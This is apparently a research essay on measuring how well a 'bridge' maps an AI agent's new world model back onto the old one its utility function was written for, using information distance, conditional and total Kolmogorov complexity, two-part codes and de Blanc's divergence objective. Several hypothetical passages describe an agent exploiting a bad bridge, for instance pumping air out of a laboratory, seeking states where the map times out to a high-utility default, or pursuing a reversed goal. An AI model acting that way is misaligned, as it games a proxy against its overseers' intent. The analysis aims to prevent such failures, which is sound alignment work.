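We single out the count in a list of particles because the programmers' utility function depends on it. Compression alone would give us no reason to do so, or to call d noise. *Algorithmic information theory* (2008), a handbook chapter, describes a similar split based only on the data. It divides a record of the positions of planets into the law of gravity with its parameters, and the errors of measurement, by looking for a short description of the regularities that leaves the rest looking random. This works for planets because the law makes the record much shorter. Stating the count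 first doesn't shorten a typical list of particles, because the bits it saves on the rest are about equal to the bits it takes to state the count.

### Normalising, and taking the smaller direction

Biologists have the same problem when they compare genomes. Vitányi and colleagues mention two related bacteria, *E. coli* and *H. influenzae*, whose genomes have about 4.8 million and 1.8 million bases. A more distant species, *A. fulgidus*, has 2.18 million. If we assume that DNA hardly compresses and count two bits per base, the identity puts *E. coli* at least 6 million bits from *H. influenzae*. *A. fulgidus* is at most about 4.4 million bits from *H. influenzae*, even if the two have nothing in common. E would therefore group *H. influenzae* with *A. fulgidus* instead of *E. coli*, because their genomes are closer in length.

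They solve this by dividing E by the larger of K(x) and K(y), which gives the normalized information distance. It ranges from 0 for equivalent strings to 1 for strings that share no information, and it still satisfies the triangle inequality, apart from small errors. *E. coli* can now be as close as 0.63 to *H. influenzae*, while an unrelated microbe stays near 1.

Normalising corrects for differences in the size of the objects, but it does not help with the box. The new description is the more complex one in every comparison, so we divide all four distances by the same K(new) and their order does not change. The full list is at distance 0, the first half at 0.5, the count at 0.96 and an empty description at 1. With a million particles, the count is at 0.99999.

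*Information Distance from a Question to an Answer*, a set of lecture slides on matching questions with answers, goes further and replaces the larger of the two conditional complexities with the smaller, to keep irrelevant information out of the conversion program. If one object contains many facts irrelevant to the other, the max counts all of them and the min does not. By the identity, the min is always the conditional complexity of the simpler description given the richer one, so when the new model is richer, the min is K(old|new).

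The minimum of the two conditional complexities does not satisfy the triangle inequality. The slides illustrate this with a man, a centaur and a horse. The man is close to the centaur and the centaur is close to the horse, but the man is not close to the horse. The empty string is a worse case because it is close to everything under this measure.

Li, Zhang and Zhu (2008), in *Answer Validation by Information Distance Calculation*, tested a normalised version of the min on 109 factual questions with 20 candidate answers each, and estimated the complexities from the number of pages that search engines returned. With Google, the right answer came first for 69.7 per cent of the questions, compared with 42.2 per cent for an older system that scored answers by word frequency. They added the right answer by hand when it was missing from the candidates, so the task was easier than answering questions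 from scratch. The comparison also doesn't show how much of the improvement came from using the min instead of the max. Still, a question and its answer are a fairly good parallel to an old and a new model, because we don't expect them to contain the same information.

### Where the symmetric distance is the right measure

E works well for descriptions that should be equivalent, because detail that appears in only one of them is then a real difference. In *Question Classification by Approximating Semantics*, Feng, Xiong and colleagues (2015) use an approximation of E to recognise that "What is the population of Canada?" and "How many people live in Canada?" are the same question. The two share few words, but they should have the same answer, and any detail requested in only one of them would matter. In their experiments, with data from more than 35 million question-answer pairs, the approximation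 made fewer classification errors than the academic and commercial systems they compared it with.

The genomes that suit this kind of measure are also similar in size. Vitányi and colleagues compared the mitochondrial DNA of 20 mammals, about 18,000 base pairs each, using a normalised distance estimated with a file compressor. The resulting family tree agreed with current biological classification in every branch and placed primates closer to the group that includes cats, horses and whales than to rodents. Because the sequences were about equally long, differences in length had almost no effect on the result, unlike in the comparison of the two bacteria.

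World models also have equivalent descriptions, for instance when an agent finds a more efficient way to represent diamonds. If the new format is supposed to hold the same facts as the old one, K(old|new) and K(new|old) should both be small. A large K(old|new) would mean that the agent had lost something in the change, and a large K(new|old) would mean that the new format contains something the old one did not. E is small only if neither has happened.

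In the box, storing the particles in reverse order, or writing 0 for up and 1 for down, changes E by at most a constant, as it should. Moving from counts to lists raises E by nearly n bits even if the agent makes no mistake, and most of those bits come from the new model being richer.

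## Recovering the old description from the new one

A bridge only has to run from the new model to the old one, so we can try ignoring the reverse direction and using K(old|new) alone. For the number of particles that are up, this is a small constant, and the 96 bits that made E large between the count and the list no longer matter.

### What the remaining bits are

If K(old|new) is large, the old description contains information that the new one does not determine, and whoever builds the bridge has to stipulate it. Suppose the old model describes a tiny diamond of 1,000 carbon atoms and gives each atom a name, which the programmers assigned at random. The new model is quantum mechanics, which treats atoms of the same kind as interchangeable and so does not include the names. A program that rebuilds the old description needs conventions for recognising carbon atoms and bonds, which might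 take a few hundred bits regardless of the diamond's size. It also needs the names, which take log₂(1000!) or about 8,530 bits, and more than twice as many for twice the atoms.

The names don't matter to the programmers' goal, because U counts carbon atoms bonded to four others whatever they are called. K(old|new) can therefore overstate the difficulty of a bridge, since it includes detail in the old model that U ignores, just as E includes such detail in the new model. To avoid this, we can require the program to recover only the part of the old description that U depends on.

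The remaining bits can also be interpreted as a probability. Suppose a computer has x as its input and runs a program chosen by coin flips. Bennett and colleagues show that K(y|x) is, up to a constant, the negative logarithm of the probability that the computer outputs y, and that most of this probability comes from the shortest program. If the new description leaves 20 bits to stipulate, a random program would turn it into the old one about once in a million tries, up to a constant factor.

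### Several model changes in a row

An agent may replace its model many times, and a useful measure should not let small losses grow out of control. The triangle inequality for E came from running one program after another, and the same argument works in one direction:

K(z|x) ≤ K(y|x) + K(z|y) + c.

Chater and Vitányi (2018) point out in *The Generalized Universal Law of Generalization* that turning a description into itself also takes no information, so symmetry is the only requirement for a distance that conditional complexity clearly fails. If an agent changes its model ten times, and recovering each model from the next takes at most 50 bits, it can recover the first model from the last with at most 500 bits plus nine constants.

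The true number of bits needed may be lower, because a later model can restore information that an earlier one lacked. Suppose the programmers' model of a million particles records only how many are up. The agent moves to a model that lists the state of each particle in the first half and omits the rest, and then to a model that lists the state of every particle. A program that computes the total from the first of these models needs about ten extra bits to state how many of the other particles are up. A program of constant length can compute the total from the full list.

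If the agent keeps only the maps between neighbouring models and applies them in sequence, it has to estimate the total from the first half. Doubling the count for that half would typically be wrong by several hundred particles, whereas a direct map from the full list has no error. The agent should therefore keep the original description and build a new bridge to it after each change.

The proof that E is the smallest admissible distance also showed that K(old|new) is minimal among one-way measures. Suppose physicists write a codebook that, for each new state, assigns short codewords to the old descriptions that seem likely and longer ones to the rest. No codeword can be shorter than K(old|new) by more than a constant, which covers the length of a program that reads the codebook. One-way complexity therefore takes account of every regularity connecting the two models that a program can exploit,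 including those nobody has noticed.

### The empty string

Bennett and colleagues rejected one-way complexity as a distance because it puts the empty string close to every string, however long and random.

The objection is right if we want to know whether two strings are alike, but for a bridge we want to know whether the new model still determines what the old one recorded. The bridge is supposed to delete the new model's extra detail, so this deletion should add little to the measured complexity.

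Human memory has a similar asymmetry. According to Chater and Vitányi, people confuse complex things with simple ones more often than the reverse. For example, they remember an irregular street plan as a grid of right angles. Chater and Vitányi attribute this to details fading in memory and assume a symmetric distance in their own theory, but the asymmetry is what would interest someone modeling forgetting.

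Part of the objection still holds, because K(old|new) can be small either when the new model contains everything in the old description or when the old description contains so little that a short program can write it without the new model. In the extreme case, the old model has a single state. Recovering it is trivial, but U is then the same for every possible future, so the agent has no reason to prefer one over another.

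An old model with one state would do no harm if the programmers really had nothing more in mind, but it becomes a problem if we use K(old|new) to choose the bridge φ. A function that sends every list of particles to the count 50 is extremely simple, and a program of constant length can compute its output from any list, so by this measure it is as good as adding up the bits. K(old|new) is therefore useful only if the old description is fixed in advance, by the programmers or by the records of the old model, rather than taken from the bridge.

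### A concept that never varies

Fixing the old description in advance isn't always enough. Suppose the programmers' model of a laboratory has a variable that is 1 when the air is breathable and 0 when it isn't, and U gives a high value to 1. The agent has logged a million moments, and the variable was 1 in all of them. The new model describes the same moments in terms of gas molecules.

K(old|new) for this log is a small constant, since a program can write a 1 for every moment in the new log without using the data about molecules. A bridge that reports breathable air when there is enough oxygen would reproduce the log, but so would one that checks only the air pressure or one that always returns 1. If the bridge always returns 1, the agent could pump all the air out of the laboratory without lowering its utility, so a low K(old|new) does not rule out this failure.

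The mutual information, K(old) − K(old|new), is small enough to serve as a warning. A string of a million ones has a complexity of at most about 29 bits plus a constant, so the new log can supply at most about that much information, all of it about the length of the log. If we give the program the length beforehand, the new log supplies nothing more. But this does not prove that the new model lacks the concept. The molecules do determine the oxygen level, but the log never shows what the old variable does when the oxygen runs out.

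### A false theory that is short

K(old|new) can never be much larger than K(old), because a program that outputs the old description can ignore its input. Any short old theory therefore gets a low score, even if it is false.

Suppose the new description is an atomic survey of a mine, with a complexity of ten million bits. One old description is a geologist's map with a complexity of a million bits. The survey determines all of the map except 2,000 bits of place names and drawing conventions. Another is a dowser's theory of where to find ore, which takes 500 bits to state and has no connection with the rock.

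| Old description | K(old) | K(old given new) | Mutual information | Share supplied by the new model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geologist's map | 1,000,000 | 2,000 | 998,000 | 99.8% |
| Dowser's theory | 500 | 500 | 0 | 0% |

The one-way complexity K(old | new) from the survey to the dowser's theory is a quarter of that from the survey to the map, although the survey contains none of the information in the dowser's theory. Mutual information ranks the map as closer to the survey, and dividing it by K(old) gives the share of the old description that the new model supplies.

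A false theory is easier to spot if we compare states as well as laws. The dowser may believe that spirits occupy some of the mine's 10,000 chambers and move unpredictably. His law is still short, but listing the occupied chambers takes up to 10,000 bits, and the survey contains none of them. A utility function that depends on the spirits would need thousands of new stipulations for every state. This check doesn't help if the theory's states are as simple as its laws.

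### Where mutual information falls short

Mutual information separates the map from the dowser's theory because the two are so different in size. It works less well for a coarse concept, such as the number of up particles in the box of 100. That count is nearly always close to 50, so it carries only about 4.4 bits on average. The logarithmic error in the formula for 100-bit strings is around 7 bits, up to a constant factor, so for a single state we can't distinguish the count from a concept unrelated to the box.

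A longer record solves this problem. If the particles take new random positions between observations, 1,000 counts contain about 4,400 bits, and the error for the 100,000 bits of lists is still only around 17 bits. The lists clearly supply the counts, but they also supply the states of the first half of the particles (50,000 bits) and the number of particles that are down, which contains exactly as much information as the number that are up. In each case the share supplied is practically 100 per cent. The test can rule out concepts that the new model doesn't supply at all, but it can't distinguish among the many it does supply.

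The amount of mutual information also doesn't tell us whether any identifiable part of the old model has survived. Bennett and colleagues warn against confusing it with common information, meaning a string that short programs can compute from each description, because two descriptions can have a lot of mutual information and very little common information. For example, take a finite number system with 2^100 elements, in which we can add, subtract, multiply and divide. Let the new description be a random line y = ax + b, given by a and b, and let the old description be a random point on it, given by its two coordinates. Each has a complexity of about 200 bits. Given the line, a program needs only the x coordinate to find the point, so K(old|new) is about 100 bits and the mutual information is also about 100 bits.

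These 100 bits do not form a string that we could extract from the line alone and also from the point alone. Suppose one program for lines and one for points always gave the same string for a line and any point on it. All points on a line would then share one string. Any two points lie on one such line or on two that meet, so all points would share the same string, which would carry no information about any of them. A harder proof extends this to programs written for one particular line and point. The new description thus supplies half of the information in the old one, but we cannot keep a specific half of the old description and stipulate the rest. This difficulty disappears when K(old|new) is close to zero, because the old description is then itself the common string.

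Even when there is common information, most of it may be irrelevant to U. *Interpretable Measures of Conceptual Similarity by Complexity-Constrained Descriptive Auto-Encoding* (Achille, Ver Steeg et al., 2024) shows that a notion of shared concepts is useful only if we strongly restrict the descriptions we allow. To compare two images, it allows only sentences in ordinary language and measures how much worse a short description of one image fits the other than it fits the image it describes. It does this in both directions and suggests that one direction alone could show how far one work contains another. For a bridge, the restriction has to come from the utility function, which determines which distinctions in the old model count.

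### Carrying knowledge forward

The opposite quantity, K(new|old), measures how much an agent still has to learn after making full use of its old model. In the mine, the geologist's map leaves about nine million of the survey's ten million bits to learn, and the dowser's theory leaves all ten million. A large K(new|old) means that the survey contains a great deal that is not on the map, which does not make the map a bad description.

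Researchers on transfer learning, which uses the solution of one task to speed up the learning of another, have tried to measure this. Mahmud and Ray (2007), in *Transfer Learning using Kolmogorov Complexity*, represent each solved task by a program that gives the probability of each possible label for an input. Their learner gives every candidate program h a starting weight of 2^(−K(h|t)), where t stands for the programs from earlier tasks, so a candidate that is easy to build from old solutions starts with an advantage. The learner then gives more weight to the candidates that fit the incoming data.

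If h is the true program, the expected sum of the squared differences between the learner's probabilities and the true ones is at most K(h|t) × ln 2, even over an endless series of predictions. If h has a complexity of 1,000 bits and earlier tasks reduce this to 100, the bound falls from about 693 to about 69. Because K(h|t) exceeds K(h) by at most a constant, irrelevant earlier tasks can hardly worsen the bound. Mahmud and Ray conclude that transfer is always justified in theory, contrary to the common belief that unrelated tasks do harm. The same inequality between K(h|t) and K(h) makes a short false theory look close to any new model.

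The learner in the theorem would need unlimited computing time, so they tested a simple substitute based on decision trees, which classify an example by asking a series of questions about it. They measured the complexity of a tree given an earlier tree by counting the nodes that do not overlap with the earlier tree, starting from the root. They ran 12 transfers using eight public databases. In each one, the learner saw 20 per cent of the data for the new task, together with trees learned from 80 per cent of the data for another. The error fell in all 12 cases, by between 19 and 72 per cent. For mushrooms, it fell from 13.8 to 3.89 per cent after transfer from a database on German credit applicants. For proteins in *E. coli*, it fell from 20.6 to 9.68 per cent after transfer from breast cancer data, about the same as the 9.8 per cent reached with four times as much protein data and no transfer.

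These results are weaker evidence for the theory than they look. The overlap counts nodes in the same position in both trees, whatever the nodes test, so the learner reuses only the shape of the old tree. The original weights favour small trees, and an old tree may have helped mainly by making larger ones more likely. The yeast database, like the *E. coli* one, is about where proteins end up in a cell, yet transfer from yeast gave an error of 11.3 per cent, a little worse than transfer from credit applicants or breast cancer. The differences between the three sources are within the variation between runs. Mahmud and Ray tried transfer only on the four tasks where the error had risen noticeably with less data.

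Tests of transfer also have to allow for the difficulty of the new task, because a network can do well on an easy task without much help from what it learned before. *k-NN as a Simple and Effective Estimator of Transferability* (2025) examines this for scores that predict, without full training, how well a network will adapt. These scores are practical estimates and do not measure conditional complexity. In one experiment, the network had learned to classify ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, and the new tasks came from three other image collections. Removing classes from these collections made the tasks simpler step by step. Six of the scores predicted the ranking of the results with an average correlation of 0.98. Two others, H-score and LogME, correlated negatively with the results because they did not account for the complexity of the task.

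Achille, Paolini and colleagues (2019), in *The Information Complexity of Learning Tasks, their Structure and their Distance*, define an asymmetric distance between tasks. For each task, they consider the simplest models that capture all the structure in the data. The distance from the first task to the second is K(p₂|p₁), where p₁ is the least helpful of the first task's models and p₂ is the second task's model that is easiest to reach from p₁. This distance satisfies the triangle inequality up to a constant. With enough data, the distance from two tasks combined to either one is only a constant, as it should be from a rich new model to an old one it contains.

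Comparing models instead of raw data removes noise. Storing 40,000 random labels from ten classes takes about 133,000 bits, but the simplest model that captures their structure, the rule that every class is equally likely, takes a constant number of bits. Comparing models would also help with the table of melting points, where most of K(old|new) came from measurement errors. Achille and colleagues trained a network on four real image collections and on three sets of 20,000, 30,000 and 40,000 images with random labels. They trained it for 180 passes through the data, then adjusted it for five more at each of several weights on a complexity penalty. As the weight increased, the network stopped memorising the random labels at about the same point for all three sets, despite their different sizes. It continued to fit the real collections at higher weights, and it still fit the simplest of them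 at the highest weights.

To estimate distances between real tasks, they replaced Kolmogorov complexity with the amount of information in a network's weights. Going from CIFAR-100 (small photographs in 100 classes) to MNIST (handwritten digits) was easier than going from MNIST to CIFAR-100. The estimated distance lacks some properties of the original, and they treat it as only a lower limit on how hard the transfer will be. They describe a network trained on slightly blurred images that could not learn to classify the sharp versions. The two tasks are almost identical, but further training did not lead from one solution to the other. An agent could face the same problem with a bridge, because a small K(old|new) means only that a short program exists, and the agent still has to find it.

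## The complexity of the map itself

K(O₀|O₁) and E(O₀,O₁) each have a single value for any pair of models, but many bridges can connect the same pair. Bennett and colleagues define both quantities for two strings, and neither formula includes a map. If two engineers propose different bridges between the same two models, both quantities stay the same, so we can't use them to tell which bridge is better. K(φ(s)|s), the length of the shortest program that computes the old state φ(s) from a new state s, does include the bridge φ, but it doesn't separate good bridges from bad ones either.

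### One state at a time

Suppose the new model has 1,024 states, each written as ten bits, and the old model has two states, 0 and 1. A map assigns 0 or 1 to each state of the new model, so we can write it as a table of 1,024 bits. There are 2^1024 such tables, or about 10^308. One of them copies the first bit of each state, but most of them look random.

For any state s and any map φ, either "print 0" or "print 1" outputs φ(s). Both programs are very short, so K(φ(s)|s) is at most a small constant at every state, even if φ is a table of coin flips. The complexity of the table itself varies much more. The table for "read the first bit" has a short description, but by the counting bound that Grünwald and Vitányi give, at most one table in 1,024 has a complexity of 1,014 bits or less.

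The two results differ because K(φ(s)|s) allows a different program for each state. We can use "print 0" for one state and "print 1" for the next, and the measure doesn't count the bits needed to record which program goes with which state. When the map is a table of coin flips, those bits make up nearly all of its description. In the box of 100 particles, K(φ(s)|s) is at most about seven bits plus a constant for every possible map, while writing out a typical map takes about 8.4 × 10^30 bits.

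A bridge therefore needs a measure of its own. K(φ) is the length of the shortest program that produces a program for φ, which must give the right output for every new state. It sets a ceiling on the cost at each state:

K(φ(s)|s) ≤ K(φ) + c.

To prove this, let p be a shortest program that outputs some program q for φ, so that p has K(φ) bits. We build a computer that takes p as its program and a state s as its input, runs p to get q, and runs q on s. It outputs φ(s) after reading K(φ) bits of program. The universal computer can produce any output of this computer from the same input with a program at most c bits longer, where c depends on neither the map nor the state.

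The inequality also gives a lower limit on K(φ). If the old description of a single state contains 8,530 bits that the new model doesn't determine, as with the randomly named atoms in the tiny diamond, every bridge that reproduces that description has a complexity of at least 8,530 bits minus a constant.

The converse fails, since the table of coin flips has a K(φ) of about 1,024 although K(φ(s)|s) is a small constant for every s. The gap grows in proportion to the number of new states.

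A much smaller gap remains even if the program has to work for only one state. Bauwens warns against reading K(x|y) as the smallest complexity of a program that turns y into x. A computer with y as its input may use y to decide where the program ends. Given n, for example, it can copy the next n bits and stop, so any n-bit string needs at most n bits plus a constant. A program written down separately has to mark its own end without using n. If that were always possible within n + c bits, there would have to be 2^n such programs for each n, and Bauwens shows that they would not all fit into the available code space. No constant bounds the difference, but it is at most logarithmic in the program's length, because we can always put that length in front of the program.

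The number of bits needed to recover the old descriptions in a log is closer to K(φ) when the log covers many states. If the agent has visited 500 different states, recovering their old descriptions takes about 500 bits when the map is a table of coin flips, and only a constant number when the map reads the first bit. For a log of all 1,024 states, the number equals K(φ) up to a constant, but no agent has a log of every state in a rich model.

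### Programs that always halt

An agent chooses between plans by comparing the states they might lead to, and it has never been in most of those states. If it observed a billion different states of the particle box every second for a billion years, it would see about one state in 40,000. The bridge has to map the unobserved states to states in the old model too, or the agent can't evaluate the plans that lead to them.

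A missing entry in a table is easy to notice, but if φ is a program, it may run forever on some states, and no general test can detect this. The agent could stop the program after a time limit and use a default old state as the output. The map is then defined everywhere, but if the default has a high utility, the agent will seek out states on which the program exceeds the limit.

A bridge can also be defined on an unvisited state and be wrong there. Suppose φ adds up the bits of every list except one, which it sends to the count 100 although only half its particles are up. This error is unlikely to show up in any log. An agent that wants as many particles up as possible would rank that list as highly as the one with every particle up, which may be much harder to reach. If the list is random, naming it adds about 100 bits to K(φ), so a preference for simple maps discourages such exceptions.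 An exception for the list that alternates between up and down adds only a few bits, so the preference does little to prevent it.

Ordinary conditional complexity K(x|y) does not account for unvisited states, because the program only has to halt on input y. Researchers in algorithmic information theory have therefore studied a stricter version, total conditional complexity CT(x|y). It is the length of the shortest program that turns y into x and also halts on every other input, whatever it outputs there.

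Requiring the program to halt on every input can greatly increase its complexity. *Game arguments in computability theory and algorithmic information theory* (Muchnik, Shen and Vyugin, 2012) proves that for every n there are two n-bit strings x and y such that a program of constant length turns y into x, but any program that does this and halts on every input has complexity at least n. This gap is about as large as possible, since a program that ignores its input and prints x always halts and takes about n bits. An earlier proof in *Game interpretation of Kolmogorov complexity* (Muchnik, Mezhirov and colleagues, 2010) had logarithmic terms in place of the constant.

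The proof uses a game between Alice and Bob. Alice assigns n-bit strings x to n-bit strings y, one at a time, and may not change an assignment. Bob lists fewer than 2^n functions, each defined on all n-bit strings. Alice starts with any pair. If Bob lists a function that maps her y to her x, she moves to an unused y and assigns it an x that none of Bob's functions so far produces from it. Such an x always exists because there are more strings than functions. Bob runs out of functions before Alice runs out of strings, so she ends with a pair in which none of his functions maps y to x.

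Now let Bob list every such function with complexity below n, which he finds by running all the short programs in parallel. Then no total program (one that halts on every input) with complexity below n can turn Alice's last y into its x. A short program can still do it by replaying the game until Alice assigns an x to y. If she never uses a given y, the replay runs forever, so this program isn't total.

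The same thing can happen when the old model records how many steps a machine takes before it stops and the new model describes the machine's wiring. A short program can simulate any machine that stops and count the steps, but it runs forever on a machine that doesn't stop. A program that always halts has to limit the simulation in some way. For the longest-running machines, specifying a high enough limit takes about as many bits as specifying the machine itself.

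In the game, Alice constructs the strings x and y solely for this purpose. *On information content in certain objects* (Vereshchagin, 2023) finds the gap between naturally defined quantities, such as the number of strings whose complexity is less than n, which depends on the programming language. For any two suitable languages, a program of constant length can compute one language's number from the other's, after a fixed shift in n. But for some pairs of languages, and for infinitely many n, a program that halts on every input needs at least (n − 5)/3 bits to do this. For n = 1,000, that would be more than 330 bits, even though both numbers describe the same thing in different terms.

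The bridges people usually propose, such as adding up bits or counting protons, halt on every state, so they don't have this problem. The problem arises when the short program searches for something that may not exist.

Always-halting programs also correspond closely to coarse-grainings. Any bridge divides the new states into non-overlapping groups, one for each old state. Vereshchagin and Shen (2016), in *Algorithmic statistics*, show that if an always-halting program turns a string x into a set containing x, then some division of the strings into groups is about as simple as the program and puts x in a group no larger than that set. Conversely, if a division is simple, a short always-halting program can find the group that contains any given string. Without the requirement to halt, a short program might sort some states and run forever on others.

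But total conditional complexity still measures one state at a time. "Print 0" and "print 1" both halt on every input, so CT(φ(s)|s) is a small constant at every state for the table of coin flips too. The program has to produce an output for the other states, but that output doesn't have to match φ. Only K(φ) requires a single program to compute φ correctly for every state.

### Maps that a short rule picks out

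K(φ) can overstate the complexity of the map when the new model already contains a complicated concept. Suppose the new states are 1,024 materials and the new model lists which of them conduct electricity, with no pattern in the list. The old model has the states "metal" and "not metal", and the programmers used "metal" for anything that conducts. K(φ) is then about 1,024 bits, because a program that produces the map without any input has to contain the whole list, but a program that has the new model as input needs only a short instruction to look up the answer. The natural correction is to use K(φ|O₀,O₁), the length of the shortest program that produces the map when it has both models as input.

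This correction gives the right bridge a low complexity, but it does the same for many useless maps. Any map that a short rule can compute from the two models now has at most constant complexity. One such rule takes the first map in alphabetical order, which sends every new state to the same old state. Another numbers the new states and assigns them to the old states in rotation. A program can also list all the maps between the two models, test each one against the old model's predictions, and output the one that gets the most wrong. This search would be impractically slow, but Kolmogorov complexity ignores running time. Changing one instruction makes the program output the best map instead, so the best and worst maps have the same complexity up to a constant.

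Requiring low complexity still excludes almost all maps. Of the roughly 10^308 maps from the 1,024-state model to the two-state model, fewer than 2^60, or about 10^18, have a complexity below 60 bits. But the simplest map probably ignores the new state, so choosing it would be a mistake. We also need to know how well each map fits.

### Adding the cost of errors

Statisticians have a similar problem when they choose between explanations of data. In *Algorithmic statistics revisited*, Vereshchagin and Shen (2015) describe a string in two parts, a set of strings that serves as the model and the string's position in that set. For a string of 100 bits, the set of all 100-bit strings is easy to specify, but the position takes 100 bits. If the set contains only the string, the position takes no bits, but the set is as complex as the string. Up to a logarithmic term, the combined length of the two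 parts is never smaller than the string's complexity, and the set containing only the string always reaches this minimum. A good explanation is a simple set for which the combined length is still close to the minimum.

We can do the same for bridges. The two-part score adds the bits for the map to the bits needed to correct its errors. Suppose that in the example with 1,024 new states, old state 1 predicts that a lamp will light and old state 0 predicts that it won't. The agent visits 1,000 different states and records whether the lamp lit, which it did half the time. If a map predicts a fraction p of these wrongly, its score is

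K(φ) + 1,000 × H(p), where H(p) = p log₂(1/p) + (1 − p) log₂(1/(1 − p)).

H(p) is the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability p. The formula treats each prediction as a toss of this coin, where heads means an error, and Grünwald and Vitányi note that the total entropy of n independent tosses is n × H(p). Here are the scores of three maps:

| Map | Bits for the map | Wrong predictions | Bits for corrections | Total |
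|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 1 | a few | 500 | 1,000 | about 1,000 |
| A 60-bit rule | 60 | 10 | 81 | 141 |
| Exact table | 1,024 | 0 | 0 | 1,024 |

Writing down what the lamp did takes 1,000 bits without any map, so neither the constant map nor the table saves anything. The 60-bit rule saves 859 bits. This is very unlikely to be luck, because at most a fraction 2^(−859) of all possible records have a complexity of 141 bits or less. Even if the rule took 160 bits in another programming language, it would still be better than the other two maps by a wide margin. The score could not reliably rank a 60-bit rule above a 90-bit rule with the same number of errors, since a different language might reverse their order.

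The 81 bits are an estimate. Listing which ten of the 1,000 predictions were wrong takes about 78 bits, and stating that there were ten takes a few more. If the lamp depends only on the state, we can also move this list into the map. The rule with its ten exceptions takes about 140 bits and fits the whole record exactly, so the table uses far more bits than it needs to avoid errors. Here, moving the exceptions into the map hardly changes the score, but it does change the agent's behaviour, because the agent plans with φ and ignores the corrections.

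Longer records favour more accurate maps, since the corrections grow with the record while the map's length stays the same. With fewer than about 65 predictions, the 60-bit rule would add more bits than it saves. In a model with so many states that they rarely repeat, a 200-bit rule that is wrong 0.5 per cent of the time gives a shorter total than a 60-bit rule that is wrong 1 per cent of the time after about 4,000 predictions. If the lamp had no pattern that a short rule could capture, the constant map and the exact table would have almost the same total length after 1,000 predictions. After 2,000, the constant map would need about 2,000 bits of corrections, while the table would still take 1,024.

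The formula can't distinguish a good bridge from a reversed one, because H(p) is the same for p and 1 − p. A map that is wrong 99 per cent of the time needs only 81 bits of corrections, the same as one that is right 99 per cent of the time. A map that reverses every old state compresses the record nearly as well as the correct one, because we can reverse its predictions, but an agent that used it would pursue the opposite of its goal. We can avoid this by fixing the assumed error rate in advance. At 1 per cent, each wrong prediction adds 6.64 bits and each right one adds 0.0145 bits, so a map with ten errors still needs 81 bits, while a map with 990 errors needs about 6,580.

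We also have to keep the record out of the map's input. If K(φ|O₀,O₁) replaces K(φ) in the score, and either model contains the log of what the lamp did, a short program can copy the right answer for every state in the log and return 0 for the rest. This map has constant complexity and makes no errors on the record, but it is useless for states the agent hasn't visited. The same can happen without a log if the models determine the predictions we are testing. A program of constant length can then search for the map with the fewest errors, however complicated that map is. Only the errors would then count, and a simple map would no longer score better than an arbitrary one that fits the same record.

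Even with these precautions, the score depends on what the record contains. In the laboratory where the air was always breathable, a bridge that always returns 1 is very short and makes no errors, so it gets the best score. In the example with the lamp, 24 states are missing from the record, and 2^24 maps agree with the best rule everywhere else. The score can separate those maps only by their complexity, so it favors the one that extends the simplest pattern.

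A good compromise between complexity and errors may not exist. Vereshchagin and Shen report that the trade-off between a model's complexity and its fit can have almost any shape. For some strings, the two-part description is no shorter than the string itself until the model takes as many bits as the string's shortest program. They call it a philosophical question whether such strings occur in real data. If an old concept behaved like this in the new model, short bridges would be useless and the agent would have to find the full one.

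### Charging for the reverse map

We may also want a map ψ from old states to new ones, perhaps to check that every old state still corresponds to something. If ψ only has to choose one realiser for each old state, and every old state has one, then including ψ adds at most a constant to the complexity of φ, whether the bridge is good or bad. Given φ, a short program can compute ψ by going through the new states in order and outputting the first one that φ sends to the required old state.

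The result is different if ψ has to reproduce the actual new states and the score includes the bits needed to correct its errors. In the lamp example, suppose the 60-bit rule and the exact table each assign half of the new states to 0 and half to 1. Identifying each new state from the old one then takes nine more bits, or about 9,000 for the 1,000 visited states. With the constant map, it takes all ten bits, or 10,000 in total. The scores become about 9,140 for the rule, 10,020 for the table and 11,000 for the constant map.

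The 60-bit rule still has the best score, but about 98 per cent of that score now comes from detail that the bridge is supposed to drop. The reverse term also gives every map that divides the states evenly the same 1,000-bit advantage over the constant map, whether or not the division is related to the lamp. E had the same problem with the particle box, where it ranked the first half of the particles far above the count.

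Counting the reverse direction makes more sense when the agent only changes the format of its model and should lose nothing. The bridge is then a bijection, a map that sends each string to exactly one string and can be run backwards. Muchnik and colleagues show that the simplest bijection that is defined everywhere and turns x into y can be much more complex than the harder of the two directions, so the bound in the Conversion Theorem doesn't carry over to such maps. The bijection's complexity is at most CT(x|y) + CT(y|x), up to a logarithmic term, and sometimes it can't be much lower. For any k, there are strings x and y with complexities of about k bits for which every such bijection has a complexity of about 2k. If k is 1,000, E(x,y) is at most about 1,000 bits, while the bijection needs about 2,000.

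In the proof of the Conversion Theorem, the computer could add the pairs connected by one colour gradually, because a program could wait for an edge of its colour. A total bijection, however, must assign every string a partner at once. Muchnik and colleagues explain that if an opponent revealed all the functions in advance, m bijections would be enough to cover m functions in each direction. Because the functions appear one at a time, the number needed grows like m², and naming one of m² bijections takes twice as many bits as naming one of m.

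## Matching predictions in both directions or in one

An agent using the two-part score judges a bridge by a record of what has happened. If the agent has both models written out in full, it can also compare their predictions, including those for states it has never visited. De Blanc's procedure for choosing φ makes this comparison in both directions.

### De Blanc's objective

De Blanc wants φ to depend only on the structure of the two models, not on the names of their states. If the models differ only in those names, φ should pair up the matching states, and if the models are nearly the same, φ should come close to doing so. He argues that both models describe the same reality, so they should resemble it and therefore each other. A perfect pairing works in both directions, so he looks for two maps at once, φ from new to old and another from old to new. He writes the second as φ⁻¹, but it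 may not be a true inverse, so we will call it ψ.

Like φ, ψ is a table of probabilities with one column for each starting state. We write T^x for a model's table of next states after action x and A for its table of observations, with subscripts 0 and 1 for the old and new models. Multiplying the tables applies them from right to left. The product ψT₀^xφ starts from a new state, translates it into the old model, predicts the result of action x there and translates the prediction back. This round trip through the old model should be close to T₁^x, the new model's own prediction. The round trip through the new model, φT₁^xψ, starts from an old state and should be close to T₀^x.

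De Blanc measures closeness by the Kullback-Leibler divergence. For a true distribution P and an approximation Q, it is

D(P‖Q) = Σ P(i) log₂(P(i)/Q(i)),

the average number of extra bits we use if we encode outcomes from P with a code designed for Q. If P is certain of an outcome to which Q gives a probability of 1/4, the divergence is 2 bits. If Q gives it a probability of zero, the divergence is infinite. For two tables, de Blanc adds up the divergences of their columns. He then chooses φ and ψ to minimise

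Σₓ D(T₁^x‖ψT₀^xφ) + D(A₁‖A₀φ) + Σₓ D(T₀^x‖φT₁^xψ) + D(A₀‖A₁ψ).

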